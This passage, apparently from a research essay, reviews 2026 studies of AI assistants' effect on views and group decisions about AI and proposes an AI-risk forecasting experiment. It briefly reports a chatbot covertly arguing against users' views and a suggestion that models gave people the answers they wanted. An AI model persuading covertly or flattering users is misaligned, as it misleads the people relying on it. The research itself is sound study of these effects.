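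An assistant's influence also depends on how people use it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez and Nikolovski (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these participants' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for participants who had a single openly persuasive conversation. A slanted assistant might therefore have little effect on people who rarely discuss AI risk with it. Asking it for a forecast raises the subject directly, so it is more like the single conversation, although the assistant may not be trying to persuade.

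### Group decisions about AI

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether such conversations make people's views of AI more alike. The study randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six AI models or to chat with one about travel. Of the 65 proposals, 34 concerned how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should give answers that some people find offensive.

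People who discussed the chatbot proposals changed their answers on them by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average views tended to move in the same direction as those of people who discussed the proposals with other citizens and questioned experts. But the spread of their answers increased by 0.10, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the human discussions. The increase may be due to chance, since it did not differ significantly from the change among people who chatted about travel (p = 0.07).

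The six models had very similar effects, yet people's views did not converge. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted. It may also be that nobody gave participants a number to copy. If people asked an assistant for the probability of a catastrophe, their estimates could converge. The experiment could not measure accuracy because it collected opinions about what chatbots should do.

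AI can also take part in a group decision on someone's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) compared three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion with AI agents themselves, sending an agent to represent them, or telling a single AI what they wanted and letting it decide. Participants preferred having a representative to relying on the single AI, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves.

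Satisfaction and fairness do not show that the group understood the risks better, though they matter in a public decision. In separate tests with simulated people, agents had more influence over the budget if they wrote longer messages or cooperated less, and some models were more influential than others. In a forecasting group, such differences would give some forecasts extra weight for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. When the agents wrote policies in ordinary prose, they agreed at the earliest opportunity in every discussion, so the researchers had them divide budgets instead to create real disagreement.

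An experiment on AI risk could ask forecasters for the chance of an AI catastrophe and for forecasts on questions about smaller AI incidents that will resolve within a year or two. Researchers would then show AIRO's forecasts to a random half of the forecasters and ask everyone again. They could compare the spread of forecasts on both kinds of question immediately, and check whether individual and crowd accuracy had improved once the incident questions resolved. If people moved just as far towards the models' forecasts on catastrophe as on incidents, they would be relying on the models' record on short-term questions to judge a question that may never resolve.
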